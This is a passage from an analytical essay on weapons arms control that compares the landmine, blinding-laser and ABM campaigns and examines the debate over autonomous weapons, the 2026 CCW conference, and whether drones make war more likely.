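This procedure produced a much stronger treaty than the CCW could have, but it meant that the largest military powers did not join. China, India and Russia stayed away from the talks, and the United States took part but never signed. Even so, states had destroyed or removed more than 53 million mines by 2022, and the United States promised in 2014 not to use mines outside the Korean peninsula.

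Scharre and Lamberth suspect that many governments joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines when tensions eased after the Cold War because they thought they were giving up weapons they didn't use anyway. Later events support this view. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Russia had been laying anti-personnel mines in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations rather than withdrawing, because the treaty does not let a country at war complete a withdrawal.

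These governments withdrew because they decided they might need mines to stop an invasion. None had found that mines harmed civilians less than people thought in 1997. Most members have stayed, but few border Russia.

### Comparing the two campaigns

Rosert and Sauer compare the campaigns against lasers and landmines on three parts of their strategy. The first is how a campaign describes the issue. A good description is simple, concrete and emotional, and connects the weapon to something people already condemn. The second is how the campaign tries to influence others, such as by winning over influential organisations, shaming governments, lobbying them with expert advice or building coalitions. The third is which forum it negotiates in, and whether it should change that forum's rules or move to another one.

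The campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines both had short messages, that blinding is cruel and that mines maim civilians. The first message matched an existing rule of war against unnecessary suffering, and the second matched the rule against weapons that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Both campaigns had the support of the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, but their methods differed greatly. The laser campaign relied on experts and quiet diplomacy within the CCW, while the landmine campaign combined quiet diplomacy with public pressure, celebrities such as Princess Diana, and a separate treaty process.

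This suggests that a mass movement isn't always necessary, but it is weaker evidence that a campaign needs a simple message about injured people. Both past cases were successes, so comparing them can't show how often campaigns with equally good messages fail. Rosert and Sauer also acknowledge that their method can't rank the ingredients or identify which combination is enough for success. They mainly wanted to advise the campaign against autonomous weapons, which they thought had copied its predecessors too closely.

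### Missile defences

An interceptor that destroys an incoming nuclear warhead harms nobody and may save a city, so the objection to missile defences was purely systemic. If either the United States or the Soviet Union built them, the other would fear that its retaliation might not get through, and would build more missiles to overwhelm the defences. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, made this argument in a 1967 speech in San Francisco.

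This argument became official policy in both the United States and the Soviet Union. The preamble to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 says that limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war. The treaty banned nationwide defences and allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. The limit was later reduced to one site.

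A more personal argument had already had some effect. In the late 1960s, people in Boston, Chicago and other American cities protested against plans to put nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. In 1969 President Nixon changed the plan so that it mainly protected missile bases in thinly populated areas. This met the residents' objection, but limiting the arms race required an agreement with the Soviet Union.

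As with lasers, the governments gave up little. The defences of the time were expensive, and many experts doubted that they would work against a large attack. The United States finished its one permitted site in 1975 and shut it down the following year. Both governments largely kept their offensive missiles, which they valued most. A companion agreement froze the number of launchers but let each side put more warheads on each missile, and both did.

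In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it did so in June 2002. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the withdrawal to concern about long-range missiles from North Korea and Iran. The 1972 argument for the treaty was about a contest between two countries and did not address a threat from a third.

It is harder to say whether that argument was correct. The number of warheads rose steeply while the treaty was in force, and the American and Russian arsenals kept shrinking for years after it ended. But Vladimir Putin described the new nuclear weapons he presented in 2018 as a response to the American withdrawal. Either way, officials on both sides found the argument convincing enough to accept limits that lasted 30 years.

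### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth argue that the success of arms control depends on whether states want it and whether they can make it work. They call the first condition *desirability*, and it depends on how horrible the weapon seems compared with its military value. Horror includes cruel injuries, civilian deaths, and the danger of an arms race or an escalating crisis, so arguments about harm in each use and about systemic effects can both contribute. Military value usually matters most. States have mostly given up poison gas but not nuclear weapons, even though nuclear weapons are more horrible, because nothing else does what nuclear weapons do.

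*Feasibility* depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can obey it in practice, whether states can check on each other, and how many states have to agree. The ABM Treaty had complicated rules, but only two countries had to accept them, and satellites could show whether each was complying. The rules also applied in peacetime, when countries are less tempted to cheat. The test ban needed more members but had a simple rule that outsiders could check. The landmine ban sounds simple, but its drafters put the complications into the definition of a mine.

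The main weakness of this account is that it has no independent measure of horror or military value. If a ban succeeds, it is easy to conclude afterwards that the weapon can't have been very useful. Scharre and Lamberth give an example that counts against this explanation. Expanding bullets, which flatten inside the body, stop an attacker more reliably than ordinary ones, which is why police forces use them. Armies have nevertheless mostly obeyed a ban on them that dates from 1899. Scharre and Lamberth concede that which weapons count as inhumane often follows from earlier bans and isn't always logical.

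### Does harm to individuals always win?

Arguments about individual harm led to the bans on lasers and landmines, but systemic arguments have also led to limits on weapons, including the ABM Treaty. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the size of their navies to avoid a ruinous race to build warships. That agreement and its successors held for about 14 years, until Japan refused to renew them. Strategic reasons also played a part when the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969.

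Arguments from individual harm have often failed. In 1915 a German submarine sank the passenger ship *Lusitania* without warning, killing more than 1,000 people. Governments responded after the war by agreeing that submarines must warn merchant ships and see to the safety of their crews. But a submarine that surfaces to give a warning is easy to ram or shoot, and it has no room for survivors. Countries had abandoned the rule by 1941, when the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Limits on bombing cities also collapsed during the Second World War. The suffering in both cases was at least as vivid as in the landmine campaign's photographs, but obeying the rules would have meant giving up too much military advantage.

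Low military value, or a good substitute, therefore explains more of these outcomes than the type of argument does. Militaries could still test bombs underground, dazzle enemy soldiers and lay anti-tank mines. A restriction that left them no such alternative would have been much harder to win, whether the argument for it was about blinding soldiers or about an arms race.

The type of argument seems to affect who has to be persuaded. Many governments could give up landmines without waiting for Russia or the United States, because each mine they didn't lay was one fewer that could maim somebody. Limiting missile defences to slow an arms race made sense only if both rivals took part. This also made the ABM Treaty more fragile. It ended when one country left, while the Mine Ban Treaty still binds about 160 countries after five left.

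## Why has the case against machines deciding to kill not produced a treaty?

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A few already exist, such as Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Members of the CCW, the UN convention that includes the ban on blinding lasers, have discussed limits on such weapons since 2014. Some of the campaigners for limits had worked on the landmine treaty, and they again argued mainly from harm in each use. But in November 2026 the members agreed only to spend two more years drafting a text, and left open whether it would be legally binding.

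Campaigners have relied on two arguments about harm in each use. One is that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants and will therefore kill people it is unlawful to attack. The other is that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, even if the target is an enemy soldier whom a human could lawfully shoot.

### Telling civilians from soldiers

The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians and attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, doubted that machines could reliably follow these rules. The sensors of the time were inadequate, but better ones would solve only part of the problem, because whether someone is a lawful target often depends on what they are doing and why. In a guerrilla war, where fighters wear ordinary clothes,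 a machine might have to distinguish a fighter from a civilian carrying a large piece of metal. It might also have to recognise that a soldier is trying to surrender.

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) argues that the laws of war, unlike the rules of chess, require interpretation. Under ICRC guidance, civilians become lawful targets only if their actions are harmful enough to affect military operations, cause that harm directly, and are meant to help one side against the other. Each condition requires someone to interpret another person's behaviour. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2019) writes that a human might realise that insurgents are burying their dead, or that someone has forced children to carry rifles, where a machine would detect only armed people.

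Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is harder still. The roboticist Noel Sharkey says software could handle the easy part of the problem, which is choosing the munition that would kill the fewest children in a nearby school. The hard part is deciding whether the target is important enough to justify any attack near a school, and that takes a commander's judgement.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that soldiers are often bad at this too. A frightened soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot first to be safe. A robot has no life to protect, so it could move closer and fire only if the stranger did. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has studied the attitudes and conduct of American troops in Iraq, thinks machines may one day obey the laws of war better than people do. Saxton (2016), in *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?*, adds that machines don't panic or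 seek revenge. The United States made a similar case in a 2018 working paper at the CCW, arguing that automation could reduce civilian casualties by helping forces identify targets and notice civilians nearby. Heyns acknowledged that if machines did prove better, armies might even have a duty to use them, just as some human rights groups have said that armies with precision bombs should use them.

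Even some opponents concede part of this. In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks machines are unlikely to follow the rules in cities for the foreseeable future, but he rejects the claim that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate. There are few civilians under the sea or in a dogfight, and tanks and artillery look different from cars and trucks on radar and infrared sensors. Inside a carefully marked zone, a machine might identify targets more reliably than a person, though it would still struggle to recognise enemies too badly wounded to fight.

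One proposed solution is for the weapon to refer the decision to a human whenever it is unsure. Sparrow objects that this would sacrifice its main military advantages, which are speed and the ability to operate without a radio link. He also argues that a machine we can't trust to judge an attack can't be trusted to detect when its judgement is doubtful. That seems too strong, since it is often possible to notice that a case is unusual without knowing how to resolve it. But his point about lost advantages is sound, and it explains why armed forces might resist such a requirement.

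Sparrow also disputes Arkin's comparison with human soldiers. He says the right standard for killing civilians deliberately or through negligence is perfection, so an army that kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself by saying that others kill three. This is a fair answer to a commander who could have spared everyone. But if the only alternatives really were two deaths and three, it would be hard to justify forbidding the safer weapon. Brian Williams has argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's much more destructive operations. Sparrow replies that a choice between two threats is not meaningful consent. He is right that their preference doesn't make the strikes just, but it is still evidence about which attacks were less dangerous.

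The argument about civilians therefore supports strict limits on where armies use autonomous weapons, and against whom, more clearly than it supports a complete ban. It also gets weaker as the machines improve. Sharkey, however, considers it the most convincing argument for a ban, because she sees no good reason to expect machines to acquire the necessary understanding of human behaviour. AI systems have become far better at interpreting images and situations since she wrote, which makes her prediction less certain. But a drone over a ruined city may still have only a poor image and a few seconds to interpret it.

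### Death by algorithm

Heyns thought a more basic question was whether it might be "inherently wrong" to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the laws of war and saved lives overall. He said that if it was, nothing else could justify their use.

Supporters of the case give different reasons why machines should not decide to kill. Heyns argues that a human must make the decision and bear moral responsibility for each life taken. Asaro thinks the law already requires this, because its rules presuppose a person who deliberates, much as a fair trial does. A 2018 report for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, which Sharkey discusses, makes two distinct claims, that the killer owes a considered decision and that the victim is entitled to some possibility of appealing to the enemy's humanity.

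Sparrow gives the most careful version of the argument. He starts from Thomas Nagel's view that soldiers must treat their enemies as persons even while trying to kill them. If a machine chooses the target, it can seem that nobody has decided whether that person should live or die. But Sparrow points out that perhaps the officer who launched the weapon made that decision, and the machine is only a tool. Someone who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates doesn't know who will be there either, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it.

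Sparrow therefore bases his argument on what using a machine to kill expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, yet people regard it as a war crime because it shows contempt for the dead person's humanity. Shared attitudes partly determine what counts as contempt, and surveys have found that many people are hostile to letting robots kill. Sparrow concludes that sending a robot to kill someone is disrespectful, even if the officer who sends it takes full responsibility.

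This answers the problem about cruise missiles, but it makes the wrongness of autonomous weapons depend on public opinion. If people became as used to these weapons as they are to missiles, the objection would fade. And if autonomous weapons were more accurate, a civilian harmed because they were banned would have a stronger complaint than a distant citizen who finds their use repugnant.

Other critics think "dignity" is too vague to settle anything. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, calls it "an essentially open concept", which is why governments that disagree about almost everything can all endorse it. According to Sharkey, Birnbacher would reserve the word for a few individual rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation or be used for someone else's purposes without consent and at serious risk. Autonomous weapons could violate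 the dignity of civilians who live in dread of them, but remotely controlled drones can cause the same dread. Birnbacher also thinks the argument applies less to soldiers, who know what war involves.

Pop raises a similar doubt in the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). If dignity lies in a person's ability to make choices, any force that harms this ability violates dignity, whether a human or a machine applies it. If dignity is a high rank that all humans share, being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult, but opponents of autonomous weapons don't usually argue that. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) adds that the moral idea of human dignity has surprisingly shallow historical roots.

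The vagueness of "dignity" alone doesn't seem to defeat the argument. The political scientists Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are vague too, and the laws of war depend on all three. A bigger problem is that the argument seems to condemn too many weapons. Saxton asks whether infantrymen killed by machine guns in the First World War died with much more dignity than the victims of an autonomous gun would. Sharkey agrees that autonomous weapons violate dignity, but says that other weapons do too.

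*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* states that opponents need to find a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always incompatible with human dignity, and that they have struggled to agree on one. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* suggests that dignity could favour autonomous weapons, since a precise weapon that kills at once might be less degrading than a crude one that leaves its victim to die slowly.

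*Crimes of dispassion* replies that such accounts describe an idealised weapon. It argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as the people they kill, because killing becomes an authorised routine and moral restraints wear away. This worry is serious, but it is about what happens to an army over many uses, so it is closer to a systemic-effects argument than a claim that each killing is wrong in itself.

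The demand for a responsible human withstands these replies better than the broader appeal to dignity. Heyns described how everyone involved in an unlawful killing by a machine might escape blame. A commander is normally liable for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known about it, and he may not understand the software. Perhaps no single programmer understands the whole system either. Heyns suggested remedies such as naming the responsible person in advance and recording every attack for later review. Saxton, who opposes a ban, also thinks it should be possible to hold a living person to account.

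### Should campaigners have put dignity first?

Rosert and Sauer share the worry about civilians, but in 2019 they advised campaigners to stop making it their main argument. If the objection is that machines can't distinguish civilians from combatants, a machine that can would be acceptable. Governments that oppose a ban already make this point, and it draws campaigners into arguments about hypothetical technology. Emphasising civilians might also produce only restrictions on use, such as a rule confining the weapons to the high seas. And it suggests that using these weapons to kill soldiers is fine, which Rosert and Sauer reject because soldiers have dignity too.

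They answered the objection that a dead man doesn't care what killed him by arguing that it matters to the person dying, and even more to the society doing the killing. A country in which no soldier has a killing on his conscience may forget why war should be limited at all. They conceded that dignity isn't a central concept in the CCW, which deals with the laws of war. But they thought the campaign might have to leave the CCW anyway, and that dignity would carry more weight in other UN bodies such as the General Assembly.

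In their 2020 comparison with the campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers, Rosert and Sauer also recommended that campaigners ask for a legal duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a type of weapon, and that they press the CCW to decide by majority vote.

Part of their case for dignity was that the public reacts to killer robots with instinctive revulsion, not legal reasoning. They cited surveys in which 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71% of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI. Polls the campaign published in 2019 found that majorities in many countries opposed the weapons, mainly because people thought the weapons would cross a moral line.

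Experiments suggest that this opposition is less firm than it looks. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz used two survey experiments with Americans to show that support for developing autonomous weapons rose when people heard that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and that people became much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. In later experiments with Americans, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that attitudes depended heavily on whether people thought the machines made more mistakes than weapons under human control. They found only limited evidence that concern about dignity increased opposition.

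A government that wants autonomous weapons will talk about rivals, accuracy and its own soldiers' lives, so these results are a problem for a campaign that relies on revulsion. They also count against Rosert and Sauer's advice, because if many people mainly care about mistakes, campaigners had good reason to talk about them, at least while the machines still made a lot of mistakes.

### From a ban to human control

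Human Rights Watch began working on the issue in 2011 by asking whether autonomous weapons were inherently indiscriminate, the charge that had worked against landmines. It then coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in April 2013 and demanded a ban. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* records that governments first discussed the subject in an international forum on 30 May 2013, when Heyns presented his report to the UN Human Rights Council. Heyns warned of "mechanical slaughter" and asked all countries to stop testing, producing and using such weapons until they had agreed on international rules.

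Dignity was part of the debate from the start. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) argued that autonomous weapons threatened the rights to life and to a remedy, and undermined human dignity. In April 2015 the CCW's chairman asked the philosopher Patrick Lin to testify on whether the weapons violated the right to life or the "laws of humanity". Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015), an essay based on that testimony, explains that "laws of humanity" refers to the Martens Clause. Under this rule, which dates from 1899, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people in war even where no treaty does. By 2018, according to the ICRC post, some governments had taken up the dignity argument too.

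Campaigners also argued from systemic effects. In 2015 nearly 4,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons and warning of an arms race. Others feared that the weapons would spread to armed groups, or that governments would go to war more readily if they could send machines instead of soldiers.

The CCW's early conclusions included little of the argument about dignity. In August 2018 its group of governmental experts listed ten possible principles to guide its work. Rosert and Sauer found that half of the principles were about law and none mentioned dignity, although the group's report said that "ethical perspectives" should play a part. This is perhaps to be expected of a body whose job is to apply the laws of war.

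Meanwhile, the campaign's main demand changed from a ban to "meaningful human control", a phrase introduced by the campaign group Article 36. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, do not see this as a radical change, because a strict enough reading of human control would rule out the same weapons. But a loose reading would rule out very little, so governments could endorse the phrase without giving anything up. Rosert and Sauer say that by 2020 most governments paid lip service to it, while only 30 CCW members wanted to start negotiating a binding rule at once. Some observers had taken signals from China as support for a ban, but only on using the weapons.

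Campaigners did not take the advice to put dignity first. Shortly before the 2026 conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, opened the talks with a similar appeal to protect civilians and prevent unnecessary suffering.

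### The November 2026 conference

In 2023 the CCW told its group of experts to write the elements of an agreement by consensus, without deciding what kind of agreement it would be. The Netherlands chaired the group and repeatedly revised a draft. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 46 governments were willing to negotiate on the basis of that draft at the end of 2025, and 76 were by early September 2026. Of the 76, 70 belonged to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members.

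The conference began in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort to obtain a binding protocol. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots published its own count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Automated Decision Research counts 130, but that includes every country that has expressed general support since it began monitoring.

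The United States preferred voluntary, non-binding norms, according to Jurist. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. It also cited its own earlier paper, which said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against countries' defence interests. Most participating governments disagreed with Russia about the law, because the existing rules were not written with automated targeting in mind.

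The talks ran over into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument instead. The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

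Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the result as a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots called the decision "watered-down".

Thöni said the next stage should work out which autonomous weapons the laws of war forbid, and which they allow but states could still regulate. The argument about civilians fits this approach well, since a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers is already unlawful. The argument about dignity fits less well, because it applies even when a machine kills a lawful target in an otherwise lawful way. States would have to add a new rule to accommodate it.

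### What stopped the treaty?

One explanation is that autonomous weapons are hard to picture and hard to define. Landmines tear off limbs and blinding lasers destroy sight, but no injury is typical of autonomous weapons, because engineers could make almost any weapon autonomous. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and an operator may switch it on for one part of a mission and off for the next. An autonomous drone can look the same as one with a remote pilot. Rosert and Sauer argue that this makes the weapons difficult to stigmatise. They add that the name "killer robots" attracted attention but made the subject sound like science fiction, which let opponents of a ban dismiss the talks as premature.

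These difficulties are real, especially for anyone who has to check whether a country is obeying the rules, but they don't explain the 2026 result very well. Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had adopted them, so a campaign can succeed without photographs of victims. A duty to keep humans in control also avoids the need to define a type of weapon, and 76 governments thought the draft was good enough to negotiate from. The US and Russian objections reported by Jurist are about whether to have new binding law at all.

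Military value better explains which countries resisted a treaty. Autonomous weapons can react faster than a human operator, need fewer people, and can keep working when the enemy jams their radio links. Remotely controlled weapons, the obvious substitute, lack these advantages. Accepting strict human control would therefore cause an army to lose much of what makes autonomy attractive, whereas an army that gave up blinding lasers could still dazzle its enemies. The New Indian Express reports that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant to accept limits. The 30 countries that wanted immediate negotiations in 2020 were mainly in the global South, and most had little to give up.

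The CCW's practice of deciding by consensus then allowed a few reluctant countries to hold back everyone else. Under majority voting, the 70 members that had already endorsed the draft might have been able to start negotiations. Rosert and Sauer point out that consensus is a CCW tradition that the convention doesn't strictly require.

The supporters could also write their own treaty outside the CCW, as Canada and its partners did with landmines. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer thought it was too early for this. No government had taken the lead as Canada had, and they estimated that a new norm needs the support of about a third of the world's states, including some influential ones. The 76 governments that backed the draft in 2026 are more than a third, and far more than supported a landmine ban in the CCW before Canada acted, so a lack of numbers is no longer a good explanation for staying.

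A better explanation may be that many supporters want a treaty that binds the countries most likely to build these weapons. As with landmines, a government could spare some people by giving up autonomous weapons on its own, but it might then face a rival whose weapons react faster than its soldiers can. The need for consensus explains why the majority didn't get its treaty in Geneva, but dropping that requirement would not have made the United States or Russia sign one.

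There is less evidence that campaigners lost because they chose the wrong argument. Their emphasis on civilians did give opponents an easy answer, since Russia can reply that the laws of war already forbid using a machine that would break them. That reply doesn't answer the objection based on dignity, which applies to lawful killings too. But Russia could reject the premise of that objection, and nothing in the record suggests that Russia or the United States would have accepted binding rules if campaigners had talked about dignity more.

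The language of dignity has produced at least one promise. AI researchers called for a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a laboratory they believed would work on autonomous weapons. As Sharkey recounts, the university's president responded that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. A university with plenty of other research to do could easily make that promise, but an army that made it would be giving up weapons that its enemies might keep.

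## Do drones and autonomous weapons make war more likely?

Opponents of autonomous weapons make several systemic-effects arguments, which would apply even if the weapons hit only lawful targets and an officer accepted full responsibility for each attack. Leaders may attack more readily when their own soldiers are not in danger, cheap weapons may reach weak states and armed groups, and machines that react faster than people may turn a crisis into a war. Much of the evidence for these arguments comes from remotely piloted drones, which about 100 countries now have, according to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. Drones provide evidence about the effects of keeping attackers out of danger, but not about what happens when machines decide how to respond to each other.

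### Attacks without casualties

Voters in democracies dislike losing soldiers, which can make leaders hesitate to use force. A leader who can send a drone instead of a piloted aircraft or an infantry company may be more willing to attack.

*The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2015) tested whether the American public thinks this way. More than 3,000 people recruited online each read a mock news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. The attack would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. Its aim was to fight terrorists, punish a state for threatening oil shipments, stop mass killings, or protect a government from its internal enemies. This made 12 versions of the story, each with about 300 readers.

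Drones had more support than ground troops whatever the aim, and more than piloted aircraft except when the aim was to stop mass killings. But changing the weapon moved the average answer only slightly, from just below "somewhat approve" towards "somewhat disapprove", a shift about the same size as the gap between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could create a majority in favour of force when the public is almost evenly divided, but were unlikely to have much effect on how often wars occur.

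Even this small effect may have little to do with soldiers' safety. Leaders choose weapons to suit the situation, so someone who reads that the government is sending drones may guess that the area is unusually dangerous for troops. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) describes three further experiments in which readers believed that the choice between drones and ground troops had depended on the weather, and support was the same for both.

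Leaders may be more sensitive than voters to the difference between drones and crewed aircraft, because they have to worry about things that survey respondents don't, such as a captured pilot appearing on foreign television. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, cites studies in which American presidents and national security officials were also more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft.

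The argument about casualties is weaker against autonomous weapons than against drones in general. A drone's pilot is already far from the battlefield, so, as Walsh and Schulzke point out, making the drone more autonomous can't make the pilot any safer. Autonomy would reduce casualties only if it let machines replace soldiers in situations where remote-controlled machines can't, such as when the enemy jams radio links.

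### After a drone is lost

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg suspected that governments generally retaliate less when they lose only a machine. If so, drones might prevent some crises from growing into wars.

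He tested the idea in seven wargames with 28 players who had military experience. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams lost a Predator drone, and the other three lost a plane with four people on board. None of the drone teams recommended military strikes in retaliation, and an officer on one of them said, "We are not going to war over a Predator". All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes.

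Seven games are not many, but the result is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three whose aircrew died is 1 in 35, since there are 35 ways to choose three teams out of seven. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

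When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack rather than air strikes. This weakens the possible objection that players showed restraint because the Predator was old and cheap, although some joked that Katunia was helping the Air Force to retire it. A bigger problem is that restraint may invite more attacks. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected no retaliation.

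His games also begin after somebody has decided to send the aircraft, so they can't test whether a government would send a drone where it wouldn't risk a pilot. In a later book, *The Remote Revolution*, he argues that drones lead governments to use force in more situations, but that the resulting clashes are less likely to escalate. MIT gives the example of Russia's frequent drone flights into NATO territory, where NATO countries usually try to shoot the drones down and the clash doesn't escalate further.

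If both effects are real, they could cancel out. If drones raised the number of clashes from 10 a year to 30 and cut the chance that each becomes a war from 3% to 1%, the expected number of wars would stay at 0.3 a year, although the people caught in the 20 extra clashes would be worse off. Nobody has measured either effect outside experiments. A researcher would need to know how many drone attacks replaced attacks by crewed aircraft, how many happened only because a drone was available, and how many of the wars that followed would have happened anyway, and there is no way to get those numbers from experiments or historical records.

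### Could easier force protect people?

Wood (2022) argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War* that moral, political and economic constraints already prevent most wars, whether or not soldiers would die in them. For example, the United States could bomb Barbados or Grenada into surrender at almost no risk to its own forces, but it doesn't. Governments that ignore those constraints tend to ignore casualties as well, as Russia has in Ukraine. Wood adds that anyone who objects to weapons because they reduce casualties should also object to body armour and field hospitals.

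These are good replies to the claim that safer soldiers would lead to war everywhere, but weaker replies to the claim that casualties matter when a government is undecided. One of Wood's own examples depends on the second claim. In 1993, nineteen American servicemen died during a peacekeeping mission in Somalia. The following year, a genocide in Rwanda killed at least 500,000 people in about 100 days, and neither the United States nor the United Nations acted to stop it. Wood blames their inaction on the political effect of the nineteen deaths. Bill Clinton, who was president at the time, later estimated that intervention could have saved 300,000 people.

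Wood thinks that autonomous weapons would remove this obstacle, and that nearly all the wars they made more likely would be humanitarian. But the fear of casualties can presumably also prevent some attacks that nobody should make. Walsh and Schulzke's results also give no reason to think that rescues would benefit most. The readers in their study were most willing to use force against terrorists, and stopping mass killings was the one aim for which drones were no more popular than piloted aircraft. Autonomous weapons might not have helped much in Rwanda anyway, since they would have had to tell the killers, many of whom wore no uniform, apart from their victims.

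Ukraine, Wood's main example, supports his argument better. NATO governments feared a war with Russia, so they sent weapons but not troops. Wood argues that advanced autonomous weapons would let outsiders help a victim of aggression almost as much as troops could, with less risk of escalation. The weapons would then help to resist a war that somebody else had started. But an aggressor's supporters could also send it such weapons.

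### The Kalashnikovs of tomorrow

In the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), AI researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons, mainly because they feared the weapons would spread. They mentioned the lower threshold for going to war only in passing. They predicted that if any major military power pushed ahead, others would follow, and autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons would not require rare and expensive materials, so the researchers expected that factories could mass-produce them and that terrorists, dictators and warlords would eventually buy them on the black market.

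*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) explains why this would be hard to prevent. The most important component is software, which is easy to copy or steal. Much of the hardware has civilian uses. For example, the laser sensors that self-driving cars use to detect their surroundings had fallen in price from tens of thousands of dollars to a few hundred. Armed groups and less scrupulous governments could also manage with cruder weapons than a professional army would accept, because their weapons wouldn't need to be reliable or lawful.

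Hamas, Hizbullah and the Islamic State had used armed drones by 2017, and drones have since spread much further. In Ukraine, both armies use enormous numbers of small drones and often build them from parts made for hobbyists. In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that has been fighting the army since 2023, used drones in May 2025 to attack Port Sudan, far from the front line. The Houthis in Yemen began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles in late 2023.

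The signatories were therefore right that cheap robotic weapons would reach armed groups. But most of these drones follow a pilot's commands or fly to fixed coordinates, and the letter expressly excluded remotely piloted ones. Some drones in Ukraine can steer themselves over the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link, usually towards a target that a person has already chosen. A ban on weapons that select their own targets would have prevented little of the spread so far. Armed groups have also obtained drone technology outside the black market. The Houthis, for instance, got much of theirs from Iran.

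Cheap drones also did not start these wars. Russia invaded Ukraine with tanks, aircraft and missiles, and Sudan's war began as a power struggle between two generals. Drones let armed groups strike targets they could not otherwise reach, which may widen or prolong a war, but they have also helped Ukraine hold off a larger army. There is therefore much better evidence that drones have spread than that their spread causes wars.

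The worst fears are about weapons that barely exist yet. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, a post written for the Future of Life Institute, warns that tiny drones could let one person kill thousands without an army. It estimates that each could cost $100. If half worked and delivery doubled the cost, each death would cost $400, so 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million.

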